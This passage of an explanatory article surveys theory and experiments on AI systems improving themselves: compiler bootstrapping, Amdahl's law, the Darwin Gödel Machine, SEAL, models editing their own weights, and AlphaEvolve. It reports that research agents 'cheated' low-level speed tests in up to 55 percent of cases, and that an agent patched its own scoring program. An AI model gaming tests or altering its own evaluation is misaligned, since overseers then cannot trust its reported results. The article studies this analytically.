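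In symbols, let P(f, l) be the agent's performance with fixed elements f and learned elements l. If the fixed elements are stuck at f₀, the agent can at best find the l that works best with f₀. If it can change f as well, f₀ is still one of its options, so its best possible result can't be worse:

max P(f, l) over all f and l ≥ max P(f₀, l) over all l

This compares the best possible results, which an agent may never approach. Schaul grants that the way an agent learns could make it harder for the agent to use its extra freedom. Eurisko, for example, was free to edit its own control code, but its edits produced only bugs.

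The argument also doesn't show how high the ceiling is. Schaul notes that some elements always stay frozen, such as the hardware's basic operations or, ultimately, the laws of physics. Every agent therefore has a ceiling, including every person. An ordinary chip can run any program that fits in memory, so only its speed and memory size limit the system, and nobody knows what the best program for today's chips could do.

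Schaul is optimistic about how far a system could improve with a lot held fixed. Most of the paper concerns closed systems, which receive no new information from outside. Schaul argues that such a system could improve vastly beyond its initial knowledge if it had enough computing power, kept generating varied experience and got feedback that stayed in line with what its designers wanted.

One hypothetical system for mathematics contains an agent, a program that checks proofs, a list of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of intermediate results. The agent earns a point for each new proof that passes the check. It can also state its own intermediate results, prove them and reuse them in later proofs. Schaul imagined this continuing until the agent proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof checker and the scoring rule never change, and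 they help the agent improve because it can't earn points with a false proof.

Few subjects have a check as reliable as a proof checker. Schaul thought that no training method for language models in 2024 gave good enough feedback for a closed system. Human judgements have to come from outside the system, and a model trained to imitate them has weaknesses that the agent can learn to exploit. In many fields, poor feedback might therefore stop an AI from improving long before its chips did.

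### A theorem about computability layers

In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks which problems an agent could ever solve, however much it rewrites itself. The theory builds on the halting problem, Turing's proof that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Lu's theorem could easily be mistaken for a proof that self-improvement can't get beyond a fixed layer, but it doesn't prove that.

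Lu's agents have access to a resource, A, that answers questions. It might be a database, a teacher or an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. A task, D, consists of a yes-or-no question about every whole number, such as whether the number is prime. The layer that belongs to A contains every task that some program with access to A could get right for all numbers:

C(A) = {D : D ≤ᴛ A}

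D ≤ᴛ A means that a program can decide D with the help of A. The program may use any amount of time and memory, as long as it always stops.

Lu proves that an agent cannot decide a task outside C(A), however many times it rewrites its problem-solving code, training code, evaluator and method of improvement. The proof assumes that a program with access to A could carry out each step of the process, including the rewriting. A single program with access to A could then simulate the whole process and decide any task the agent decides, so that task must already be in C(A). Self-revision therefore cannot enable the agent to solve the halting problem for programs that use A.

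To reach a stronger layer, the agent would need a new resource, B, that lets programs decide everything they could with A, plus at least one task that no program with A could decide. A finite set of training data can't be such a resource, because a programmer could have written the same data into a program that uses A. A new source of answers could be, even if the agent's code stayed the same. One example would be a device that solved the halting problem, although nobody knows how to build one.

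Lu's layers are different from the layers engineers build. A cheap laptop and the world's largest data centre are in the same layer if both have enough storage, and an AI could redesign its scaffold, weights, system software and chips without leaving it. The theorem does cap the layer a system can reach, but there is no evidence that people are above that cap, since nobody has a general method for solving the halting problem either. Lu states that the theorem sets no limit on practical improvement, and gives the example of an agent that stores every answer it works out. The number of questions it can answer quickly can keep growing without end while the agent stays in its layer.

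Lu also ran a small experiment on improvement within a layer. Programs had to identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher yes-or-no questions. The larger version had 4,096 possible rules. Since an answer can't be relied on to rule out more than half of those remaining, no program can guarantee success in fewer than 12 questions. All the programs took exactly 12. They differed in the order of their questions, which affected how many other answers they could deduce along the way.

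Partway through, Lu changed which inputs came up most often. A program that kept revising its order of questions could then determine about 50 percent of answers with certainty, averaged over the process, compared with 9 percent for a program that had stopped revising. But a simple fixed rule for choosing questions did slightly better, at 53 percent, in about a ninth of the time. The amount of information in an answer sets the minimum of 12 questions, so better chips wouldn't reduce it.

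*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no procedure can certify, for every agent and every proposed self-modification, whether the modification is an improvement. Neither this result nor the one by Zhang and colleagues about predicting successors prevents an AI from testing a particular change.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A much simpler example shows a real program reaching a ceiling. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used it in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". The essay, as Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, describes it, examines the worry that AI programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end. Chiang compared such programs to compilers. A compiler is itself a program, so it can translate its own source code into machine code:

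1. An engineer writes source code, S, for a compiler that produces very fast programs. The only compiler available is an old one that produces slow programs.
2. The old compiler translates S. The result, X₁, produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old compiler made it. Suppose it takes 60 seconds to translate a certain program.
3. X₁ translates S. The result, X₂, does the same work as X₁ but runs fast, and translates that program in 20 seconds.
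4. X₂ translates S, and the result is another copy of X₂.

The improvement ends there because X₁ and X₂ both follow the instructions in S, so they give the same output for the same input and differ only in how long they take. X₁ produces X₂ from S, so X₂ must also produce X₂ from S. When engineers build GCC, a widely used compiler, they use this as a test by having it compile itself repeatedly and checking that the last two versions match.

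The forum comment *the missing piece* (2019) writes the final state as X(S) = X and points out that many other pieces of machine code have the same property. Some ignore their input and print themselves, so a program that has stopped changing isn't necessarily a good one.

Yampolskiy's optimiser also ran out of gains, but it took several passes. The compiler stops after one because its optimisation methods are written in its source code, S, which the process never changes. The limit therefore comes from the fixed source code. A faster chip would reduce the 20 seconds, but X₂ would still produce only copies of itself.

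Now suppose the compiler could also invent optimisation methods and add them to S. Each new method might make all programs faster, including the one that searches for methods. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new methods get harder to find. Suppose each method makes the search run 10 percent faster. If each method takes 20 percent more searching than the last, the time between discoveries grows by about 9 percent each time. If each takes only 5 percent more, the time shrinks by about 4.5 percent each time.

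In the faster case, the compiler would find infinitely many methods in 2,200 days, or about six years. That can't happen, because a given chip needs some minimum time for any job, so new methods can't make everything 10 percent faster forever. But the calculation doesn't show how much faster the compiler would become before reaching that limit.

New methods wouldn't run out. Computer scientists have proved that for any optimising compiler there is a better one, a result jokingly called the full employment theorem for compiler writers. A perfect compiler would have to recognise every program that runs forever without doing anything, which would solve the halting problem, and no program can do that. But the next method might help with only one program that nobody uses.

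Chiang's comparison therefore holds for an AI that repeatedly applies the same procedure to itself, but it is much less convincing for one that can do research, since people came up with the methods in S through research.

### The part of each round that stays slow

Even an AI that invents methods may have to wait for things it can't speed up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and engineers now use his formula for any job that people can only partly speed up:

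speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time that someone can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

In a hypothetical 100-day round of improvement, an AI spends 80 days writing code and analysing results, and 20 days waiting for a step whose length is set by a fixed layer, such as a final training run on the available chips. If the AI does its own work 10 times faster, the round takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster overall. If it works 100 times faster, the round takes 20.8 days, about 4.8 times faster. Even if its work took no time, the round would still take 20 days, so the overall speed-up always stays below 5 times.

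This caps the rate of improvement. If each round makes the AI 10 percent better at some task, it improves by a factor of about 1.4 in a year with 100-day rounds and about 5.7 with 20-day rounds, and the gains keep compounding after that. Amdahl's law alone can't show that improvement will be slow, because that depends on how long the wait is and how much each round achieves.

Nor does the wait have to stay at 20 days. An AI might find a training method that needs fewer calculations, or learn to predict the result from a smaller run. It could also test more ideas at the same time if it had enough chips, so that each round achieved more without getting shorter. (How long people take to make new chips is a separate matter, which affects the generation time much more.)

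Adding chips runs into a similar problem, because the chips have to wait for one another. *How Amdahl's Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* discusses brain simulations. Brain cells work in milliseconds, and electronic ones could work in nanoseconds, about a million times faster. Yet simulators with a million or more processors perform poorly.

Amdahl's law applies when an improvement affects only part of the time a job takes. Some improvements affect all of it, and these multiply. The computing time for a programming job is roughly:

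attempts × operations per attempt × time per operation

A better scaffold might halve the number of attempts a job takes. A more efficient model might need a quarter of the operations per attempt, and better system software might run them 1.5 times faster. Together these would make the job 2 × 4 × 1.5 = 12 times faster on the same chips. The chips limit only how fast each operation can run, so an AI that had already reached that limit could still improve by needing fewer attempts or fewer operations.

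### How much faster one calculation became

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration of how much a system can improve while its chip stays fixed. Lampson, whose account of layers appears earlier, is one of the co-authors. The "Top" is software, algorithms and the way engineers organise hardware, and the "Bottom" is the physics and manufacture of transistors. Transistors can't get much smaller, so Leiserson and his colleagues expected future gains in speed to come mostly from the Top.

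Their example is the multiplication of two large matrices, or tables of numbers, which is also the main calculation in running and training AI models. The simplest program for it has only about four lines of Python. One of the co-authors presented a version of the same exercise in an MIT lecture, and Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives these times for matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

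| Version of the program | Time in seconds | Compared with the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,041.67 (almost six hours) | – |
| Java | 2,387.32 | 8.8 times faster |
| C | 1,155.77 | 2.1 times faster |
| C, with the loops in a different order | 177.68 | 6.5 times faster |
| The same, with the compiler's optimisation turned on | 54.63 | 3.3 times faster |

Python is slow because it runs through an interpreter, while C is compiled and avoids this. Java falls in between. Changing the order of the loops changes the order in which the program reads numbers from memory, but not the answer. Processors fetch neighbouring numbers together, so a program that uses neighbours one after another spends much less time waiting for data. The last step in the table required no programming, only a compiler setting that turns on more optimization.

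The gains multiply, and the final version in the table is 385 times faster than the Python one, but it used only 0.3 percent of what the processor could do. The next steps are to divide the work among all the processor's cores, process the matrices in blocks small enough to stay in fast memory, and use special instructions that operate on several numbers at once. According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, Leiserson and colleagues found in their own tests that C was 47 times faster than Python and that the fully tuned program, which took about 0.4 seconds, was 62,806 times faster. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would take about 32 years to match that gain.

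The possible speedup in this example also has a limit. The standard method takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. Schardl's figures imply that the processor could do at most about 836 billion a second, so the job can't take less than about 0.16 seconds. The Python program took about 128,000 times that minimum. The fully tuned program took about 2.5 times as long as the minimum, so further tuning could have made it at most about 2.5 times faster.

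A different method can get past this ceiling, because it needs fewer operations. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about a fifth as many multiplications as the standard method, though the extra additions use up much of the gain. For four-by-four matrices, Strassen's method takes 49 multiplications. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to search for better algorithms, found a small improvement that people had missed for 56 years, a method that takes 48.

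Most of the wasted time in the Python program comes from the layers. The interpreter hides the processor's instructions, which makes Python easy to write and lets the same program run on many machines. The language also hides how the numbers are arranged in memory, so a programmer can put the loops in a slow order without noticing. Companies accept this waste because a programmer's time usually costs more than the computer's. An AI that could tune code cheaply might remove much of this waste without changing the chips.

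AI systems have much less room to speed up than that factor of 60,000. Researchers often write AI programs in Python, but the Python code mostly calls libraries that are already tuned. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* notes that the popular ones are written in compiled C and C++. Large training runs commonly use roughly 30 to 50 percent of their chips' maximum speed, so perfect tuning, if achievable, would make them two or three times faster.

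Some operations in widely used libraries could still be much faster. The same paper describes a method for multiplying large matrices of whole numbers that is 8 to 30 times faster than the standard command in the Python library NumPy. NumPy uses highly tuned code for fractional numbers but not for whole numbers, which few people need to multiply in such quantities. AI models mostly use fractional numbers, so they would gain little from this method. An AI looking for inefficient code would probably find more of it in programs that nobody has had a reason to tune. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* similarly predicts that gains across computing will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will have diminishing returns.

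If chips stay fixed, most further improvement in AI has to come from better methods. By common estimates, better methods have reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by roughly a factor of three each year. A chip's maximum speed doesn't limit these gains, since they reduce the number of operations. But researchers made them while their supply of chips for experiments was growing quickly, so progress might have been slower with a fixed supply.

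### Felten's case for logarithmic returns

In January 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten argued on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that large improvements in software might produce only small improvements in what the software can do. He pointed out that exponential growth doesn't have to be explosive. A savings account that pays 1 percent interest grows exponentially but slowly. He also noted that computing power had grown by about 60 percent a year, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase in total, but had changed society only gradually.

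Felten's main evidence was chess. Chess players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent against them. From the 1980s on, the computers that ran chess programs became exponentially faster, and the programs' algorithms improved at a similar pace. But the programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years.

If designing AI is like playing chess, then a machine that is many times more intelligent is only slightly better at designing the next one. Felten put this into an equation in which intelligence, I, grows in proportion to its own logarithm:

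dI/dt = c · log I

After a long time T, intelligence is then roughly proportional to T log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line. From year 10 to year 100, T log T becomes 20 times larger. If intelligence instead doubled every year, it would become about 10²⁷ times larger over the same period. Felten found it very plausible that AI design works like chess, though he didn't claim to know that it does. He thought people who predict an explosion had to explain why AI design wouldn't work this way.

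The argument works well as a reply to Good, who thought an explosion would follow "unquestionably" from machines that design better machines. It is weaker as a forecast, because the straight line depends on the unit of measurement. Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. When a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially, so someone who plotted the odds could use the same games as evidence for exponential returns. Neither graph shows how much better a machine gets at designing its successor, and there is no agreed unit for that.

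Chess programs also surpassed people despite slow growth on the Elo scale. One beat the world champion in 1997, and programs continued to improve at about the same rate until no person had a realistic chance against them. A sceptic who accepts Felten's argument can expect gradual progress, but needs another reason to think it will stop near the human level.

Felten's argument applies even to an AI that can change every layer, but it also suggests how much fixing the chips would slow improvement. If chess ratings rise with the logarithm of the product of computing speed and algorithmic efficiency, the two contributions add up. Since both grew at similar rates, chess programs on unchanged computers would have improved about half as fast. That is a fairly mild limit, and probably an underestimate, because some better algorithms are useful only on faster machines. Neural networks, for example,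 have made chess programs much stronger since the late 2010s, but they would have been far too slow on the computers of the 1980s.

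## What self-modifying AI systems have changed in experiments

Since 2025, researchers have let AI systems edit their own scaffolds and weights, and some of the low-level code used to train them. Each experiment left important parts fixed, usually the underlying model, the training method or the tests used to decide which changes to keep.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems is a programming agent that rewrites its own scaffold. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is worthwhile, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used programming tests instead. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It had a language model, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. The search then repeated these steps:

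1. Choose a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent.
2. Have a second language model read the record of a problem the parent failed and suggest a general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on ten problems, and on more if it does well.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, discard it.

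A new agent can enter the archive even if it scores worse than its parent. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for choosing parents. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to:

σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the share of problems the agent solves, c is the number of children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If neither of two agents has children, the search is about ten times as likely to pick one that solves 50 percent of the problems as one that solves 20 percent. Once the better agent has four children, and the weaker one still has none, the search is only about twice as likely to pick the better one. The search favours good agents but sometimes returns to weaker ones. This helped, because two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents.

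After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The original agent solved 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The improvements were the kind a human engineer might make. Later agents could view selected lines of a file, replace one passage without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that the search had not used, solved 19 percent of SWE-bench problems with the original scaffold and 59.5 percent with the evolved one. But the best agent only roughly matched a good open-source agent designed by people, so the experiment is better evidence that an agent can catch up with human scaffold design than that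 it can go far beyond it.

The weights never changed. The agent also couldn't edit the archive, the tests, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions to the second model. It could edit the code it used to make edits, so it could change part of its improvement procedure.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improved agents never used their new abilities to edit anything. In the other, there was no archive, and the search always edited the latest working agent. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, collected the scores:

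| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any edits | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive | 23% | 14% |

Removing the archive eliminated almost all the improvement. But an editor that never improved still produced well over half of the full gain, so most of the gain did not depend on the agent getting better at editing.

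### How much of the gain came from selection

He studied the public logs of these runs. A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven problems and broke about six, out of 58. If the second model's diagnoses were useful, an edit should have been more likely to fix the failure that prompted it than the parent's other failures. He found no sign of this. Of 145 edits, 12 fixed the failure that prompted them, while about 16 would be expected to do so if the diagnoses made no difference.

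He then simulated the search with edits that were as likely to hurt as to help. The best simulated agent typically scored 51 percent, compared with 50 percent in the real run. When the original agent made every edit, the simulated score was 44 percent and the real one 39. Without an archive, the scores were 24 and 23. A search can therefore steadily raise its best score by making many changes that are useless on average and keeping the ones that happen to work, much as Thompson's circuit search did.

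The gains still seem real, since a scaffold that had merely been lucky on one set of problems wouldn't have helped a different model so much. He also took some of the simulation's numbers from the same runs, so the match shows that selection could explain the results but doesn't rule out other causes. Even so, the match weakens the claim that the system accelerated its own progress. The simulated scores also varied widely, from 37 to 65 percent for the full system and from 31 to 59 percent with the original agent as editor, so the gap between 50 and 39 percent in the real runs could easily be chance.

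Self-editing did have one clear advantage, which was that it produced working agents more often. On SWE-bench, 49 percent of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 percent when the original agent edited all its descendants. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 percent. The original agent apparently had more trouble editing its descendants as their code became less like its own.

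### Later experiments with scaffolds

Later work gives more reliable estimates of how much an agent can gain by editing its scaffold. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports twelve searches for each combination of model and benchmark, with the final agents scored on problems the searches had not used. The average score on Polyglot rose from 57.4 to 65.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 22.0 to 28.4 percent with GPT-4o, an older model. The method used a simple formula, fitted to earlier edits, to predict which proposed edit was most worth testing. The paper also tested the method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that favors parents whose descendants do well. That method reached 64.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.7 percent with GPT-4o.

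These gains of four to eight points are much smaller than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain on SWE-bench. The experiments used different benchmarks, models and starting scaffolds, so the results don't contradict each other. The smaller gains are less likely to reflect luck because they come from many runs and fresh problems.

Some successors reach much higher scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) adds edits based on comparing one agent's attempts at several tasks or two agents' attempts at the same task. Darzi and colleagues quote its results as 78.3 percent on 60 SWE-bench problems and 93.3 percent on Polyglot. But it used a newer model, so its final scores don't show how much the editing contributed.

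The systems above improve at programming, which their designers hope will also make them better at editing themselves. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a more direct target, the research agents built by their company, Weco AI. These agents run experiments to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. Their system, AIDE², rewrites one of these agents and keeps a rewrite only if the new agent gets better results on data it cannot see.

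In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of an agent and kept seven, raising the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The seven came at proposals 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so the gains continued but came no faster as the agent improved. Two more runs kept only two and four rewrites. On four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent did at least as well as the engineers' version. The final agent explored several approaches to a problem in parallel, and its prompts were up to about 50 times shorter because it no longer reread its whole history at each step.

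However, the engineers' own agent made the edits using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agent it edited ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. So the main run is an example of one fixed AI system improving another rather than itself.

The agent was also able to affect its own scoring. One task's scoring program crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch improved the scoring, but a system that can repair its own test might also be able to rig it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) removes task scores from the loop. Its agent tries several edits in parallel, compares evidence from the versions that pass a basic check, and combines what it learns into a single change. This avoids the need to run benchmarks, but nothing in such a loop directly measures whether the agent is solving more problems.

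### Models that write their own training data

A better scaffold can only make better use of what a model can already do. Changing the weights could add new knowledge or abilities, and the simplest way for a model to influence its weights is to write its own training examples.

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, taught a model to do this with a system called SEAL. In its main experiment, the model had to absorb a short passage so that it could later answer questions without seeing it. Each round worked as follows:

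1. The model read 50 passages and, for each one, wrote five sets of statements that followed from it.
2. An ordinary training program trained a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. Each copy answered questions about the passage from memory.
4. The program trained the original model to write more sets like the ones that had worked best.

Before any training on the passages, the model answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly. Training on the passages themselves raised the score only to 33.5 percent, while training on statements the model wrote raised it to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of learning to write better statements, the model scored 47.0 percent, slightly more than the 46.3 percent it scored with statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

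Further rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the model had settled on a style that broke each passage into simple facts. People provided the questions, the training method and the instruction to list each passage's implications.

When Zweiger and colleagues trained a model on one passage after another and kept all the changes, it gradually forgot the earlier passages. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this to the lack of any check before a change becomes permanent, and adds a check that can reject a harmful update or reduce its size.

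Another danger is that the model's outputs become too similar. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four variants of a related method for storing new information in weights. Between the second and fourth rounds, the number of distinct outputs per hundred fell in all four variants, in one of them from 82 to 5. Accuracy in a different variant dropped from 35.1 percent in the second round to 6.7 percent in the third. Accuracy held up better in the other three, and in one it was still rising in the fourth round.

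Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, gave a SEAL-style model more freedom by letting it write the instruction that determined the form of its training data and choose settings such as how strongly to adjust the weights. Its best result was 45.1 percent, while a simple human-written instruction to rewrite the passage in a few different ways reached 50.3 percent. The model's instructions soon became similar. Showing it a record of its best and worst earlier instructions helped for a while, but could also make its instructions converge faster. The model could have written the human instruction itself but found nothing as good, much as Eurisko failed to improve its own control code.

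### Models that edit their weights directly

In SEAL, a standard training program still calculated every change to the weights. Two experiments from November 2026 removed that program and had models write the changes themselves.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, gave a model with 27 billion weights its own answers to 500 maths problems and tools for examining its internal activity. One method, which they suggested in the prompt, compares the activity in part of the network when the model gets problems wrong with the activity when it gets them right. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction d. The model can then weaken what that part of the network produces in this direction:

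W ← W − α · d dᵀ W

Here W is a table of weights and α is the fraction to remove. If activity in this direction contributes to mistakes, removing some of it may reduce them. The model doesn't have to process billions of numbers or identify what each weight does.

In each round, eight separate sessions of the model each wrote one edit. A program tested each edit on another 500 problems, with four answers to each problem, and kept the best edit if it beat the current model. The edited model then wrote the next round's edits, so the model was improving the system that produced them.

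The gains over five rounds were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. The third was only two more correct answers out of 2,000. Choosing the best of eight edits also favours edits that scored well by chance, so the results on 500 problems not used in the choice are more informative. On those problems, the loop produced a small gain, from 76.30 to 77.75 percent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

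*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain in a different 27-billion-weight model. This model had an obvious fault, sometimes repeating itself until it ran out of space. In one answer it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The task was to find an edit that reduced such failures without lowering accuracy. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent.

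In this experiment, the model made the final decision about its own edits after a program tested them on problems the model had not seen. It withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and two of the remaining three edits produced clear gains. The self-modification was not recursive, because every session began with the original weights and so no edited model wrote the next edit.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. A model with 2 billion weights made no edit. One with 4 billion made edits that left it unable to solve any problems, then withdrew the edits, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. The reader who predicted in 2008 that most AIs would die when they modified their own minds was right about the last two models. But they had worked on copies, so the failures wasted only computing time.

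Fan and colleagues also damaged a copy of the 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one table with noise, which left it able to solve almost nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged table and repaired the copy using only maths problems written as text. The repaired copy regained 83 percent of the original accuracy on tasks with images. The noise was about 200 times as large as the normal variation in the weights, so this fault was much easier to find than an ordinary weakness in reasoning.

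These results weaken the claim that a model can't edit its own weights because nobody understands them. A model can find some useful edits by comparing its successes and failures. But in both experiments, people gave the model access to its weights and built the tools for examining them, and the gains were modest compared with what ordinary training can achieve.

### Low-level code and chips

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found a better way to multiply four-by-four matrices, has changed lower layers. Cheong and colleagues write that it keeps an archive of tested programs, shows some of them to a language model and asks for changes. The language model stays frozen. Engineers can use the system on any program whose results a computer can score, including the programs that train language models.

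In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks. This made an important piece of code 23 percent faster on average and cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on, by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also made another operation used in language models about 32 percent faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

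Amdahl's law explains why a 23 percent gain in the code's speed cut training time by only 1 percent, since the figures imply that the code accounted for only about 5 percent of that time. Halving the training time would take about 69 separate savings of 1 percent. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each cycle of this loop took months. AI companies have since given agents much more of their research, as the next section describes.

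AlphaEvolve's change to chip design was smaller still. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code before the chip is manufactured, and AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from the description of one matrix-multiplication circuit in Google's chips. The chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google planned to include it in a future chip. Google's standard design software had caught the same inefficiency at a later stage, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip. It still shows that an AI can influence the bottom layer through the route the sceptics described, in which people approve a design and a factory makes it.

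Speed tests for low-level code can be misleading. Srikanth and colleagues had their research agents write faster code for individual operations, then put the code into real training programs to see whether it was still faster. They counted a case as cheating when the agent improved the test result without a matching improvement in real use. The cheating rate was 55 percent for the agent AIDE² started with, 32 percent for its final version and 39 percent for the engineers' agent. Even the best agent's results therefore had to be checked in realistic conditions.

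### Whether any system got better at improving

Researchers can test whether a system has become better at finding improvements, as well as at its tasks, by giving the original and improved versions the same improvement job and comparing the results.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of this kind. They modified the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent could also edit the procedure that decides what to change. Each agent was a single program with two parts, one that did tasks and one that edited the whole program, including itself. The language model and the tests stayed fixed and, in the main experiments, so did the rule for choosing parent agents.

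After 100 rounds, the agents had improved at two unrelated tasks. Their accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from zero to 71 percent, and their score for designing the goals used to train a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Accuracy started at zero only because the original agent answered in the wrong format. The parts of the agents that did the editing had also acquired a record of which versions did well and a memory for explanations and plans.

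Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then moved these evolved agents to a new subject, grading solutions to difficult maths problems, and stopped the editing parts from changing further. The table shows the typical score there after 50 rounds.

| What came from the earlier runs | Score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Only the part that does tasks | 0.100 |
| Only the part that edits | 0.620 |
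| Both parts | 0.630 |

This is good evidence that a system improved its ability to improve, and that the ability carried over to another subject. But all the agents began at zero on the new subject, the original agent because its answers were again in the wrong format, so part of the advantage may come from fixing such basic faults better. A longer comparison, in which the editing parts could keep changing for 200 rounds, gave weaker evidence. Agents that started from the evolved versions reached 0.640 and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The evolved agents learned faster, but it isn't clear that they could reach higher scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

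AIDE² included a similar test, which Srikanth and colleagues called the ignition test. They used an agent from the middle of the main run as the editor and compared it with the engineers' agent in the same role. Each made 50 attempts to improve the same starting agent, in three separate runs. The average final grades were 0.780 with the evolved editor and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The evolved editor got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but three runs each were too few to tell whether the difference was luck.

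An analysis by He of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs showed that agents with higher scores did not make better edits, and that the average benefit of an edit fell over successive generations. SEAL did improve its learning in one way, by learning to produce better training data, but the benefit mostly levelled off after two rounds.

The more immediate problems in these experiments were running out of useful edits, losing variety, and telling real gains from lucky ones. No experiment stalled because the system couldn't alter its chips, although faster or more plentiful chips would have made real gains easier to identify by allowing more tests. The systems also used frozen or fairly small models, so the results are weaker evidence of what a company could achieve by applying its strongest model to every layer at once.

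### Which layers have changed

In the table, an automatic change is one that took effect during an experiment without a person approving it. People still set up every experiment and chose its goals.

| Layer | Changed automatically | Changed after people approved | Not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, memory, search strategy and, in *Hyperagents*, the procedure for making edits | – | The rules for choosing parents and keeping versions, in the main experiments |
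| Weights | Small updates from self-written training data; direct edits to a few tables of weights | – | All the weights of a large model at once |
| Training code and data | Training examples and some training settings | – | The basic method of training |
| System software | – | Code for matrix multiplication and other operations; a scheduling rule for data centres | The operating system |
| Chips | – | The description of one arithmetic circuit, for a future chip | The chips the systems were running on |

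## AI building its successors inside AI companies

In most of these experiments, an AI could change only one or two layers, but an AI company can change nearly all of them. Its staff and its AI agents can edit scaffolds, training code and data, start a training run that replaces the weights, rewrite system software, and order chips or help design new ones. If the improving system is the whole company, the layers differ mainly in how long they take to change.

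The sceptics' point that a program can't alter what it runs on therefore matters much less inside AI companies. But access to every layer doesn't by itself cause runaway improvement. People at these companies had this access before AI could help them, and they used it to make each model better than the last. Improvement becomes recursive only if each new model makes the company better at building the next one.

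Layers still affect what each agent inside an AI company can do, but the company chooses these limits and can change them. An agent might have permission to edit training code but not to start a large training run. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every action by agents on the main internal platform, and it blocked about one action in 47,000 in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

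### How much of the work AI does

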